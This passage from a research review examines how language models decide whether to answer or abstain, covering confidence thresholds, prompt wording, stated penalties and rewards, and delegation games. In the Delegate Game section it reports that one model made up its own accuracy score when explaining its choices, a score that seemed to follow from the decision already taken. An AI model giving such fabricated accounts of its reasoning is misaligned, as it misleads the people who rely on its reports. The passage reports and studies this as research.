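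GPT-4o switches gradually from abstaining to answering over a wide range of confidence. The logistic model still predicts abstention on about 27% of questions when confidence is 20 percentage points above the threshold, and it predicts answers at the same rate when confidence is 20 points below. Confidence alone gives a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means predicting every choice perfectly. Koriat and Goldsmith's thresholds correctly sorted 92% of their students' decisions. The two statistics measure different things, but GPT-4o clearly follows its threshold much more loosely than the students did.

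GPT-4o also gained little from being selective. It got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 when it could decline. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the 566 questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered.

### Other explanations for the same choices

A model could decline questions because they look hard, without estimating its own chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues tested three measures that might explain GPT-4o's choices in this way. The first was the difficulty score. The second was a retrieval score, which measured how closely the question matched the Wikipedia articles that a search returned. The third represented the question's wording as ten numbers, using a program that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

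| Single predictor of GPT-4o's abstention | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Wording | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

When all of these predictors were included together, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as any other. Difficulty no longer had a clear effect for GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Qwen, but it still did for Gemma.

The researchers measured difficulty as GPT-4o's own average success rate on a question over 20 runs, with the options shuffled each time. GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence on one presentation of the question much more closely than they followed this success rate. This is consistent with GPT-4o using an internal signal to decide whether to answer, even if that signal is often wrong.

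The control for wording is weaker because its ten numbers retain only 23% of the variation in the original representation of the questions. It could have missed a habit of declining certain topics. But most such rules would apply to the question, whereas the confidence signal depends on the options. The researchers found no usable information about confidence in Gemma's internal activations when it had just read the question but not yet the options. By the last token before its answer, the activations predicted both token-probability confidence and verbal confidence fairly well.

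These late activations also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers removed everything the two confidence measures could explain. They scored the prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen declined question ranks above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The remaining signal scored 0.77, and still 0.75 after controlling for difficulty, retrieval and wording. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this signal is. They recorded it in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain and no instruction to be careful, so much of what determines which questions it declines is in place before any prompt about abstaining.

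### Two kinds of confidence

Kumaran and colleagues describe the model's task in two stages, in which the model forms its confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They don't claim to have found two separate steps in its computation.

Verbal confidence complicates the first stage because it predicted abstention about as well as token-probability confidence did, despite being a poor guide to accuracy. For GPT-4o, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.55, against 0.75 for token-probability confidence. Adding verbal confidence to a statistical model that already included token-probability confidence and all the controls raised the pseudo-R² from 0.15 to 0.22. For all four language models, each measure improved the predictions when the other was already included. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

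It seems odd that a measure with so little information about correctness predicts abstention so well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines this in a follow-up. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, without being told that a second step would follow. They were then shown their own answer and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know".

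For each measure of confidence, Kumaran took its AUROC for predicting the later decision and subtracted its AUROC for predicting correctness. If confidence is only an estimate of correctness, we might expect the difference to be small. Across four models and two sets of questions, the median difference was 0.13 for verbal confidence on the ten-step scale and 0.02 for token-probability confidence.

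One possible explanation, which Kumaran considers, is that verbal confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever it falls below a threshold. Verbal confidence would then predict abstention very well, because it directly determines the decision, but would predict correctness less well because of the noise. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that it shares with token-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting correctness. This result alone doesn't rule out the explanation, because noise that affects both the rating and the decision could leave a similar remainder.

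Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a measure of "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand by an answer. In two Gemma models, the internal state just after the answer already contained information about the later decision, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. This strengthens the case that the model itself contributes to the choice, but weakens the case that it compares a probability of being right with a threshold. If the first stage produces something closer to a readiness to answer, part of the decision is made at that stage, and explaining the decision by a threshold fitted to verbal confidence is partly circular.

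### What the prompt contributed

Kumaran and colleagues call the second phase "free abstention" and describe the fitted thresholds as implicit, but the prompt encouraged the model to abstain. It told the model to be very careful and that "it's better to be safe than sorry," warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and instructed it to choose option 5 if no answer was clearly correct.

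That last sentence implies that an error is worse than an unnecessary abstention but doesn't say how much worse, so that was left to each model. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the optimal rule matches a fitted threshold of 77% to a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer, and Gemma's 38% to a penalty of about 0.6. Gemma was given the same advice to be safe, yet it answered as though an error lost fewer points than a right answer gained. Differences this large suggest that the level of caution depends heavily on the model, but we can't tell from them where any of the thresholds would be without the advice.

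The warning about missing answers also makes option 5 harder to interpret, because a model could choose it after concluding that the right answer isn't listed, even without doubting its own knowledge. All 1,000 questions did list a right answer, so every use of option 5 counts as abstention here, but the prompt didn't include that information.

What an option to decline means can change how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models medical questions with the correct diagnosis missing from the list and varied the wording of the option to decline. On one set of clinical cases, GPT-5.2 declined more than 50% of the time when the option rejected the listed diagnoses, but only 25% when it admitted uncertainty. On average, models declined least when the option was to ask for help. Declining was correct in all these cases, so the test differs from one of abstention on answerable questions.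 Even so, Kumaran and colleagues might have found lower thresholds if option 5 had been "I don't know".

Simply giving models the option to abstain can make them abstain much more often. Moon asked 12 checkpoints of small open models short factual questions, with no scoring rule, and found an average abstention rate of 4%. The rate rose to 54% after Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", which doesn't advise caution or hint at a penalty for errors. The effect varied by model. Abstention rose from 1% to 81% in the final version of OLMo 2 7B, but only from 2% to 23% in the final version of Tulu 3 8B.

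The line names a way to abstain and also restricts the form of the reply, so either could have caused the rise. Moon tested the two parts separately, though in prompts that differed in other ways. Permission to abstain, with no restriction on form, produced 55% abstention. Adding a request to be brief to a stated scoring rule lowered abstention. The mention of abstaining therefore probably caused the rise.

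It is hard to say what threshold a model has when the prompt states none, because its behavior depends on whether the prompt mentions abstaining. Without a mention, most of these models hardly ever abstain, which corresponds to a threshold near zero. When the prompt does mention it, they abstain often, at rates that vary with the wording and the model. The evidence that confidence is linked to abstention is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted whether a model abstained across different framings of the prompt.

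A single fitted threshold also doesn't show whether the threshold would change with the stakes. A permanent 77% threshold would produce the same curve as one that the model had raised to 77% because the prompt made errors sound serious. In later phases, Kumaran and colleagues altered the models' activations and told them what threshold to use, but neither change tests what a model does when the stakes are different and the prompt states no threshold.

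### Learning a threshold from a teammate's record

Ackerman's Delegate Game, in which a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate, comes closer to such a test. Before the game starts, the model sees 50 earlier questions, its own answers to them and whether the teammate got each one right. The model should answer when its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's accuracy, and hand the question over when it is lower. The best threshold is therefore 36% if the teammate got 18 of the 50 right, and 80% if the teammate got 40 right.

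Wrong answers lose no points in this game. But a model that answers gives up the chance that its teammate would have been right, and it has to infer that chance from the examples. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates. The offer in the prompt is the same whatever the teammate's record, so neither a fixed habit nor a reaction to the offer can explain this, and the models must have used the record somehow.

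The models could have responded to the teammate's skill without using their own confidence, for example by handing over a random 30% of questions to a poor teammate and a random 70% to a good one. Ackerman therefore also examined which questions the models kept. The models had answered all the questions themselves in an earlier test without a teammate. Ackerman calculated the correlation between success on that test and the decision to answer in the game, controlling for surface features such as topic and question length.

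Across 17 models and four sets of questions, this correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed a clear effect on all four sets. But success is only a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman replaced success with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. On the multiple-choice questions, most of these models were more likely to keep questions on which their entropy had been low, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

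One objection is that confidence could affect the decision mechanically. In the game, the model gives either an answer or the symbol for delegating, so a strong candidate answer might make that symbol less likely. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The correlations shrank but generally remained.

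In Ackerman's results, the visible features of a question, together with the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they went with questions on which the model did better. For instance, several models tended to delegate factual questions with a numerical answer, though they were better than average at those.

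The models also had strong general tendencies to answer or to delegate. Ackerman measured these by comparing the probability of the model's top answer with the teammate's accuracy, and weighted each error by the difference. Answering at 40% confidence when the teammate is 70% accurate counts as overconfidence with a weight of 0.3, and delegating to the same teammate at 90% confidence counts as underconfidence with a weight of 0.2. Four OpenAI models, each tested on two sets of questions in two formats, showed a significant bias towards answering in every case but one. Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. In one game it delegated to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 questions right, and its stated reason was to see whether the teammate might know this one.

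Because the bias was so consistent within one company's models, Ackerman suspects that later training produced it. The bias could also help explain why GPT-5 did relatively poorly, because a model that answers nearly every question has few chances to show that it can identify the ones to hand over.

The models' explanations for their choices were of little help. Claude Opus 4.1 tracked the teammate's score fairly well but made up its own, since the prompt didn't include how many of its answers were right. The made-up score appeared to follow from the decision, as the model once gave 22% when it delegated and 64% when it answered.

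If a model combined all the available information well, the team would get more questions right than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, with gains of 5.4 percentage points on a set of scientific questions and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have alone.

Ackerman also tried a version with explicit payoffs, in which the model could pass on a question or answer it for +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Compared with the choice to delegate, the choice to pass depended more on the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer, and there was some sign that it depended less on entropy. Describing the same kind of decision as an exam with penalties may have encouraged the models to imitate a typical test-taker.

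The Delegate Game shows that models can pick up an incentive from examples and that their uncertainty affects which questions they answer themselves. It doesn't establish that they combine the two by comparing their confidence with the teammate's accuracy. Testing this would mean fitting a separate threshold for each of several levels of teammate accuracy and checking whether the threshold rises with that accuracy. Delegating may also come more easily than saying "I don't know", since the question still gets an answer. The model also read the teammate's record in the prompt, rather than answering a question, losing something and then facing the next one.

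### Stakes implied by a situation

People often adjust how cautious they are without being given a scoring rule. For example, a pharmacist might guess at a pub quiz but check a reference book before advising on a dose. Very little research has tested whether language models do the same when deciding whether to answer or abstain.

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, gave models 100 questions about matters such as leaving a partner, fleeing a war or investing an inheritance. The models often asked for more information, and asked more questions as the scenarios became less clear-cut. But the original 100 questions have no correct answers, so a model's caution can't be compared with its chance of being right. Every scenario was serious, so the trend reflects ambiguity more than stakes.

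In a second experiment, Cahyono and Subramanian recorded the activations of a small Qwen model on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts and computed the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activations made its replies more hesitant. It may also have disrupted them, since in one published example the altered model was asked whether to take a walk or do some stretching and warned against buying a new laptop. The experiment is some evidence that stakes have a detectable effect inside a model, but it does not show whether that effect changes which questions the model answers.

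Other prompts both raise the stakes and give an instruction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, includes a prompt in which the writer faces prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes. The same prompt tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident" and otherwise to say "I Don't Know". If a model abstains more with this prompt, the threat and the instruction would explain the change equally well. To separate them, a study would need to ask the same factual question in a trivial and a serious setting, and either use identical wording about abstaining in both or leave it out of both.

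### Learning from wins and losses

The closest study of experienced feedback, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. Before each decision, it stated its chance of success. After each attempt, it learned the outcome and its total profit, and it could still see the whole history. The researchers ran 512 such series and chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract had an expected profit of about zero, the same as declining every contract.

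Some models became much more selective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell from a much higher level to about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and little of the gain came from better judgement about which tasks they could do.

The implied threshold was 50% throughout. All the models continued to overestimate their chances of success, which they put above 50% on average. In many of the larger models, acceptance fell much more than stated confidence, so experience appears to have raised their thresholds. Barkan and colleagues interpret the pattern as risk aversion, in which a possible loss weighs more than an equal gain. They find the decisions approximately rational given the models' stated chances of success, and attribute the poor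 results to overconfidence.

A fixed threshold could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a risk-averse model always requires 75% confidence, and a few failures lower its confidence on most contracts from 78% to 72%. That small drop would make it switch from accepting most contracts to declining most of them. Distinguishing this from a rising threshold would require fitting the threshold separately for early and late contracts.

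The payoffs also appeared in the prompt and never changed. A model could learn from its failures that it was worse at programming than it had assumed, but it already knew how much each failure cost. An experiment on learned incentives would leave that amount out of the prompt. One group of models might lose $1 for each failure and another $9, and the models could learn the amount only from their running totals. If the second group came to require more confidence before accepting a task, while both groups stated the same confidence on the same tasks, the models would have adjusted their thresholds to an incentive the prompt didn't describe.

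## Experiments that state rewards and penalties

A prompt can state the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention without saying how sure the model should be before it answers. To do well, the model must work out the threshold those payoffs imply, estimate its chance of being right, and answer only if that estimate is above the threshold. In five studies with this design, raising the penalty for a wrong answer usually had little effect on how often models abstained, while other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

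### Larger penalties, similar choices

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every prompt allowed the reply "I don't know", which appeared as a fifth option on the multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the prompt. These penalties imply thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%. The researchers asked for an answer that "maximizes the expected reward" and invited the model to think step by step. A control prompt stated no payoffs.

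On the school problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. They got 85% to 96% of these problems right, so answering nearly everything was a good policy when the penalty for an error was 1 point, but a very bad one when it was 100. At that penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 96% right averages 0.96 − 0.04 × 100 = −3.04 points per question, while a model that never answers gets zero.

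On the medical questions, error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, and Mohamadi and colleagues recorded no abstentions in about 70,000 replies. The zero is a little suspicious, because the same format did produce abstentions on GPQA, and a fault in the answer-extraction code would give the same result.

GPQA was the exception. GPT-4o abstained on 22 of the 448 questions under the control prompt and on 93 when the penalty was 100. Abstentions by DeepSeek's V3 model rose from 7 to 49. The models found these questions much harder, so their confidence probably fell below whatever threshold they had on more of them. But with the penalty at 100, GPT-4o still answered about four fifths of the questions, when it should have answered only those it was 99% sure of.

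One reply by DeepSeek's V3 model to a school problem suggests that the decision whether to answer could be close. With a penalty of 5, the model wrote that a question about two salaries was ambiguous, discussed the possible loss and gave "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then added "But if forced to choose", although the prompt did not require an answer, and gave a wrong number.

Wang and colleagues also found little response to penalties in ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their test, RiskEval, uses questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They varied only the penalty in the prompt, from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the implied threshold from 9% to 99%. The models continued to answer nearly all the questions, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

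The prompt's wording may have encouraged the models to answer whatever the penalty. After listing the payoffs, it told them to "Provide your best answer" and state their confidence. In a second version, Wang and colleagues told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This made almost no difference, so the models probably hadn't just overlooked the option to abstain. But the second version still included the request for a best answer, and a prompt without it would have been a cleaner test.

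### Do the choices fit the stated confidence?

To check whether models act on the confidence they report, Wang and colleagues calculated policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model makes the optimal choice given its stated confidence. For example, if a model reports 80% confidence and the penalty is 10, the threshold for answering is 91%, so only abstaining counts as consistent, whether or not the model's answer would be right.

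They also calculated what each model would have scored if it had followed the rule, by ignoring its own choice of whether to answer and counting its answer only if its stated confidence was high enough to meet the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are average points divided by one plus the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

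| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own choices | Score under the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

A model can have high policy consistency and still make poor decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models and the lowest score under the rule. It often stated a confidence above the threshold, so answering was the consistent choice, but most of its answers were wrong.

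GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, made the consistent choice on only 15% of questions, but when its choice was inconsistent, its stated confidence was usually just below the threshold, which ranged from 91% to 99%. The shortfall averaged 6 percentage points over all questions. At a penalty of 100, each percentage point of shortfall loses about 1 point per question, so these choices still lowered its score considerably. But most of its loss came from its extreme overconfidence.

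All ten models scored higher under the rule, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The results on this exam are weak evidence for this conclusion, because all ten models still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The penalties are so high that the rule calls for abstaining at almost any stated confidence, so much of the gain comes from answering fewer questions.

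The results on GPQA across all penalties are more convincing. GPT-5 mini scored 0.252 with its own choices and 0.320 under the rule, while always abstaining would again have scored 0. When penalties range from low to high, a policy that adjusts to them does better than always answering or always abstaining, and GPT-5 mini's stated confidence was good enough to support such a policy.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be the belief behind its choice. This matters for GPT-5 nano's results on the school problems, where it stated an average confidence of 81% but got about 97% right. At penalties of 10 and above, its choices broke the rule on 98% of the questions, nearly always because it answered when its stated confidence was too low. It still scored 0.005, slightly more than the 0.002 it would have scored by following the rule. Its choices may have depended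 on an internal estimate more accurate than the number it reported, or it may have had a habit of answering that happened to suit easy questions.

In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence predicted abstention well. That is consistent with these results, because stated confidence can predict which questions a model declines without determining how many it declines. A model could always decline the questions on which its stated confidence is lowest and still decline the same number at every penalty.

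The caveat also affects the main finding. A model whose internal confidence was 99.9% on every question would be right to answer at all of these penalties, so its choices would match those of a model that ignored the penalty. Telling the two apart requires payoffs that make answering a mistake at any level of confidence.

### Payoffs that make confidence irrelevant

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) included a condition in which right answers and abstentions both earned 0 points and wrong answers lost 1. Answering could therefore match the expected score of abstaining only if the model was certain to be right. The prompt included these payoffs and the goal of scoring as high as possible. The model could reason before choosing one of four options or the letter N to abstain.

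The six models came from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. Judging by their scores when they had to answer, they got 37% to 57% of these GPQA questions right, so there was little basis for certainty in their answers. Yet they abstained on only 6% to 42% of them.

The models also made the opposite mistake, abstaining on some questions when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost none. Under those rules, even a blind guess was worth making. A simple bias towards answering can't explain both results.

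Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with pure gambles. The model could bet on one of four boxes or decline to bet, with the same payoffs as before. They measured how often each model declined across 100 versions of the prompt, some with doors instead of boxes. When a winning bet earned nothing and a losing bet lost a point, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They also nearly always declined when a win earned a little and a loss took away much more. Their choices were less reliable when the gamble was favourable, and they sometimes still declined.

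Wu and colleagues interpret the difference as a failure to combine skills. Answering a question under penalties takes three skills: finding an answer, estimating the chance that it is right, and weighing the possible gain against the possible loss. The gamble requires only the last, because the chance of winning is known to be one in four. On this view, the models can reason about expected values but often fail to do so while also answering a question.

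To test this, the researchers split the task into three separate calls to the model, a method called prompt chaining. In the first call the model answered the question, in the second it estimated the probability that the answer was right, and in the third it used that probability and the payoffs to decide whether to answer. They compared this with a single prompt that listed the same three steps. The table gives average scores for the six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which implies a threshold of 89%. The highest possible score is 1, and always abstaining scores 0.

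| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs and no option to abstain | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs and an option to abstain | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| The same, with three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Neither stating the payoffs nor listing the steps in one prompt improved the scores much, but running each step in a separate call helped a lot. Separate calls also helped two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. On GPQA, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. But most of the scores with separate calls are still below zero, so the method usually did worse than never answering, which scores zero.

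With separate calls, the models calculated expected values in their replies much more often. In one reply, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, and it answered. In another reply with the same confidence and payoffs, a model skipped the calculation and abstained because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. That was too cautious, since the loss was much less likely.

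Poor confidence estimates limited the benefit. With separate calls, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA when a wrong answer lost 8 points, but −1.12 when it lost only 4. A smaller penalty should never lower a good decision-maker's score. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o often stated a confidence such as 85%, between the 80% threshold for the smaller penalty and the 89% threshold for the larger one. It then abstained under the larger penalty and answered, often wrongly, under the smaller one.

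Wu and colleagues also found that the model's confidence estimates were better calibrated when it was given only the letter of its answer than when it was also given the reasoning behind it. The better-calibrated estimates led to higher scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### A rule the models have but don't use

The gambles and the separate calls suggest that these models can derive a decision from payoffs, but they often don't when the payoffs come with a question. Quine thought that a rule can guide people only if they know it and can state it. These models seem to meet that condition, but the rule still doesn't guide most of their answers.

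Whether the rule counts as the model's own depends on how much help we allow. With separate calls, the researchers decide that the model should estimate its confidence, and they pass that estimate to the call that makes the decision. The model can do the calculation, but it does so only because they set up the problem.

The failure to combine skills doesn't fully explain the condition in which a right answer earned nothing, because working out that answering can't gain a point takes no confidence estimate or multiplication. A trained habit of answering exam questions explains this result more easily. It also fits the gambles, which contain no exam question to trigger the habit. Separate calls might also weaken the habit, because the model has already given its answer before it has to decide.

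Mohamadi and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They argue that training which rewards any right answer, and scores "I don't know" no higher than an error, gives models a habit of answering that a prompt can't override. Their prompting results fit that explanation but don't test it, because those experiments didn't compare models with different training. The claim is also too strong for GPT-4o, which abstained four times as often on GPQA when the prompt stated a penalty of 100 as when it stated no payoffs.

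None of these studies told the model its chance of being right while also keeping the exam question in the prompt. Doing so would help separate the two explanations. If the models then decided as well as they do with gambles, their difficulty would be in combining the steps. If they still submitted too many answers, the more likely cause would be the presence of the question.

When the penalty for a wrong answer is small, Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain. With 8 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, separate calls lowered the average score on GPQA from 0.41 to 0.36, because the models abstained on questions where even a random guess had a positive expected score. The advice is sensible, but it means that the person who writes the prompt decides whether the model answers.

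### Paying the model to abstain

The studies above gave 0 points for abstaining. Zong and colleagues gave a positive reward, which mattered more than the penalty. They started from the payoffs of their main tests on PopQA (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The results below are for the model they call GPT-5 mini, but an appendix gives its identifier as GPT-5.5, so it isn't certain which model they ran. The shares of questions answered are calculated from the error rates and the shares of right and wrong candidate answers that the model gave.

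| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Implied threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, although it should have made the model abstain on nearly everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 reduced the share of questions the model answered to 43%. It should have answered none, because even a certainly right answer earns 39 points less than "I don't know" under those payoffs. Confidence should therefore not affect the decision in this test, just as in the condition where a right answer earned nothing.

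When abstaining earned 40 points, the model gave 68% of its correct candidate answers and only 22% of its wrong ones. It behaved as though it had raised its threshold to a moderate level, although under these payoffs it should never have answered.

This model reacted to the larger reward for abstaining but not to the larger penalty. That fits a model that responds mainly to how attractive the prompt makes "I don't know", since one that derived its threshold from all three payoffs would react strongly to both changes.

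However, Zong and colleagues also found that multiplying all three payoffs by the same number changed almost nothing. An ideal decision-maker would also ignore such scaling, and the result is evidence that the model wasn't simply reacting to big numbers. Perhaps the model compares the rewards for abstaining and for a right answer, and gives little weight to the size of the penalty. This would also explain why it answered somewhat more often when a right answer earned 100 points.

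Whether errors were penalized at all seems to have mattered, although raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 made little further difference. In a separate set of tests, Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 points and set the penalty at either 0 or 1, which implied thresholds from 20% to 90%. At each reward, the model abstained more often with a penalty of 1 than with none.

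Across all these tests, the error rate among the model's answers fell steadily as it abstained more, and the results lay close to a single curve. This fits a threshold that moves along a single confidence ranking, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the same questions to answer under different prompts.

### Words that matter more than points

Parts of the prompt unrelated to payoffs changed how often the model answered at least as much as the payoffs did. In their full prompt, Zong and colleagues stated the payoffs, asked for a confidence rating and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions with this prompt, compared with 68% when only the principles were removed and 25% when only the request for confidence was removed.

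The payoffs implied a threshold of 70% in all three cases. Asking the model for a numerical confidence rating therefore more than doubled the share of questions it answered. Increasing the penalty a hundredfold did not change that share. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study were more cautious after rating their confidence, whereas the model answered more questions when asked for a rating.

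The relative effect of payoffs and principles varied by model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Llama model, adding the principles improved the selection of answers more than adding a reward for abstaining did. The principles are a general appeal to honesty and don't state a threshold, so these models were responding to something other than payoff arithmetic.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared wording and penalties more directly. They removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and excluded doubtful cases, which left 1,118 questions. A model could pick one of the remaining options or abstain. This differs from ordinary abstention because none of the available options is correct. To check that a wrong choice didn't just reflect poor mathematics, they looked at questions that the model had answered correctly in all three attempts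 when the right option was present.

Under the scoring stated in the prompt, a right answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2. None of the available choices was right. Kim and Jung also varied the instruction, telling the models only to maximise the expected score, to abstain if unsure, or to abstain if no choice was correct. The table gives the share of previously solved questions on which three of the models picked a wrong option. The two penalty columns use the instruction to abstain if no choice was correct, and the three instruction columns use a penalty of 1.

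| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | "Maximise score" | "If unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The penalty again made almost no difference, but that doesn't indicate a fault here, because a model that has worked out the answer and sees that it is missing should abstain at all of these penalties. The implied threshold also moves only from 11% to 33%, and a model that had solved the problem would rarely have a confidence in that range. We can therefore learn little from these results about whether models can adjust to a penalty.

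The instructions had a clearer effect. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to abstain if no choice was correct cut its wrong choices by more than two thirds, while telling it to abstain if unsure didn't help. That makes sense if the model was sure about the mathematics and assumed that one of the options had to be right. The more effective instruction also told the model that the right answer might be missing, so it may have worked by changing what the model believed about the options, without changing how much confidence it required.

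One of GPT-5 mini's replies fits this explanation. The model correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 3 and noted that this was not among the choices. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer and chose it. A penalty would have prevented this error only if it had led the model to doubt that the question was sound.

### How the designs could produce different results

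The studies all found that models adjust to penalties far less than the payoffs require, but they differ on how often models abstain. For example, GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of obscure factual questions in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, when the prompt contained no scoring rule. In RiskEval, it answered most questions on a much harder exam when each error lost it 10 points or more.

The kind of question may partly explain this. A model either recalls someone's birthday or doesn't, and training may have taught it to decline questions of that kind. With enough work, it can nearly always reach some answer to a mathematics problem, and a multiple-choice question gives it answers to choose from.

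The prompts also differed in ways that could affect the decision.

| Study | Points for abstaining | What the prompt asked for | Reasoning before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 0 | The highest expected reward | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | The model's best answer and its confidence | Allowed |
| Wu and colleagues | 0 | The highest score | Yes |
| Zong and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.8, and 40 in one test | "I don't know" if the model truly didn't know | No |
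| Kim and Jung | 0 | Depended on the instruction | Yes, in the main tests |

Zong and colleagues made abstaining unusually easy. Their prompt told the model to follow "I don't know" with its best guess in the same reply, so it could receive the reward for abstaining and still give the user an answer. In the other studies, abstaining meant giving no answer at all, which a model trained to be helpful may be less likely to do.

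The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini little chance to calculate. They set it to its minimal level of reasoning and required the reply to begin with "Answer:", so it had to decide before it could write out any expected values. It stated its confidence only afterwards. This could explain why it did not respond to the difference between losing 1 point and losing 100. It can't fully explain the other results, though, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested could reason at length before they chose, but still often skipped the calculation unless it was a separate task.

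Wu and colleagues told the model to aim for a high score, as did Mohamadi and colleagues. Zong and colleagues told the model what it would receive but never told it to get as many points as possible. When it answered questions despite an offer of 40 points for abstaining, it may have prioritized answering the user's question over the score. That explanation doesn't apply to the models that kept answering when a right answer earned nothing, because their prompt made the score the goal.

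Most of the models in these studies are no longer among the strongest. The best evidence that models have a rule they don't use comes from the gambles and separate calls, which involved models from 2024 and early 2025. Kim and Jung also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only at a single penalty. When the right option was missing and the prompt told them to abstain in that case, the two models still picked a wrong option on 10% and 19%, respectively, of the problems they had previously solved. Those figures can't show whether either model would adjust its threshold if the penalty changed.

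## Experiments that state a confidence threshold

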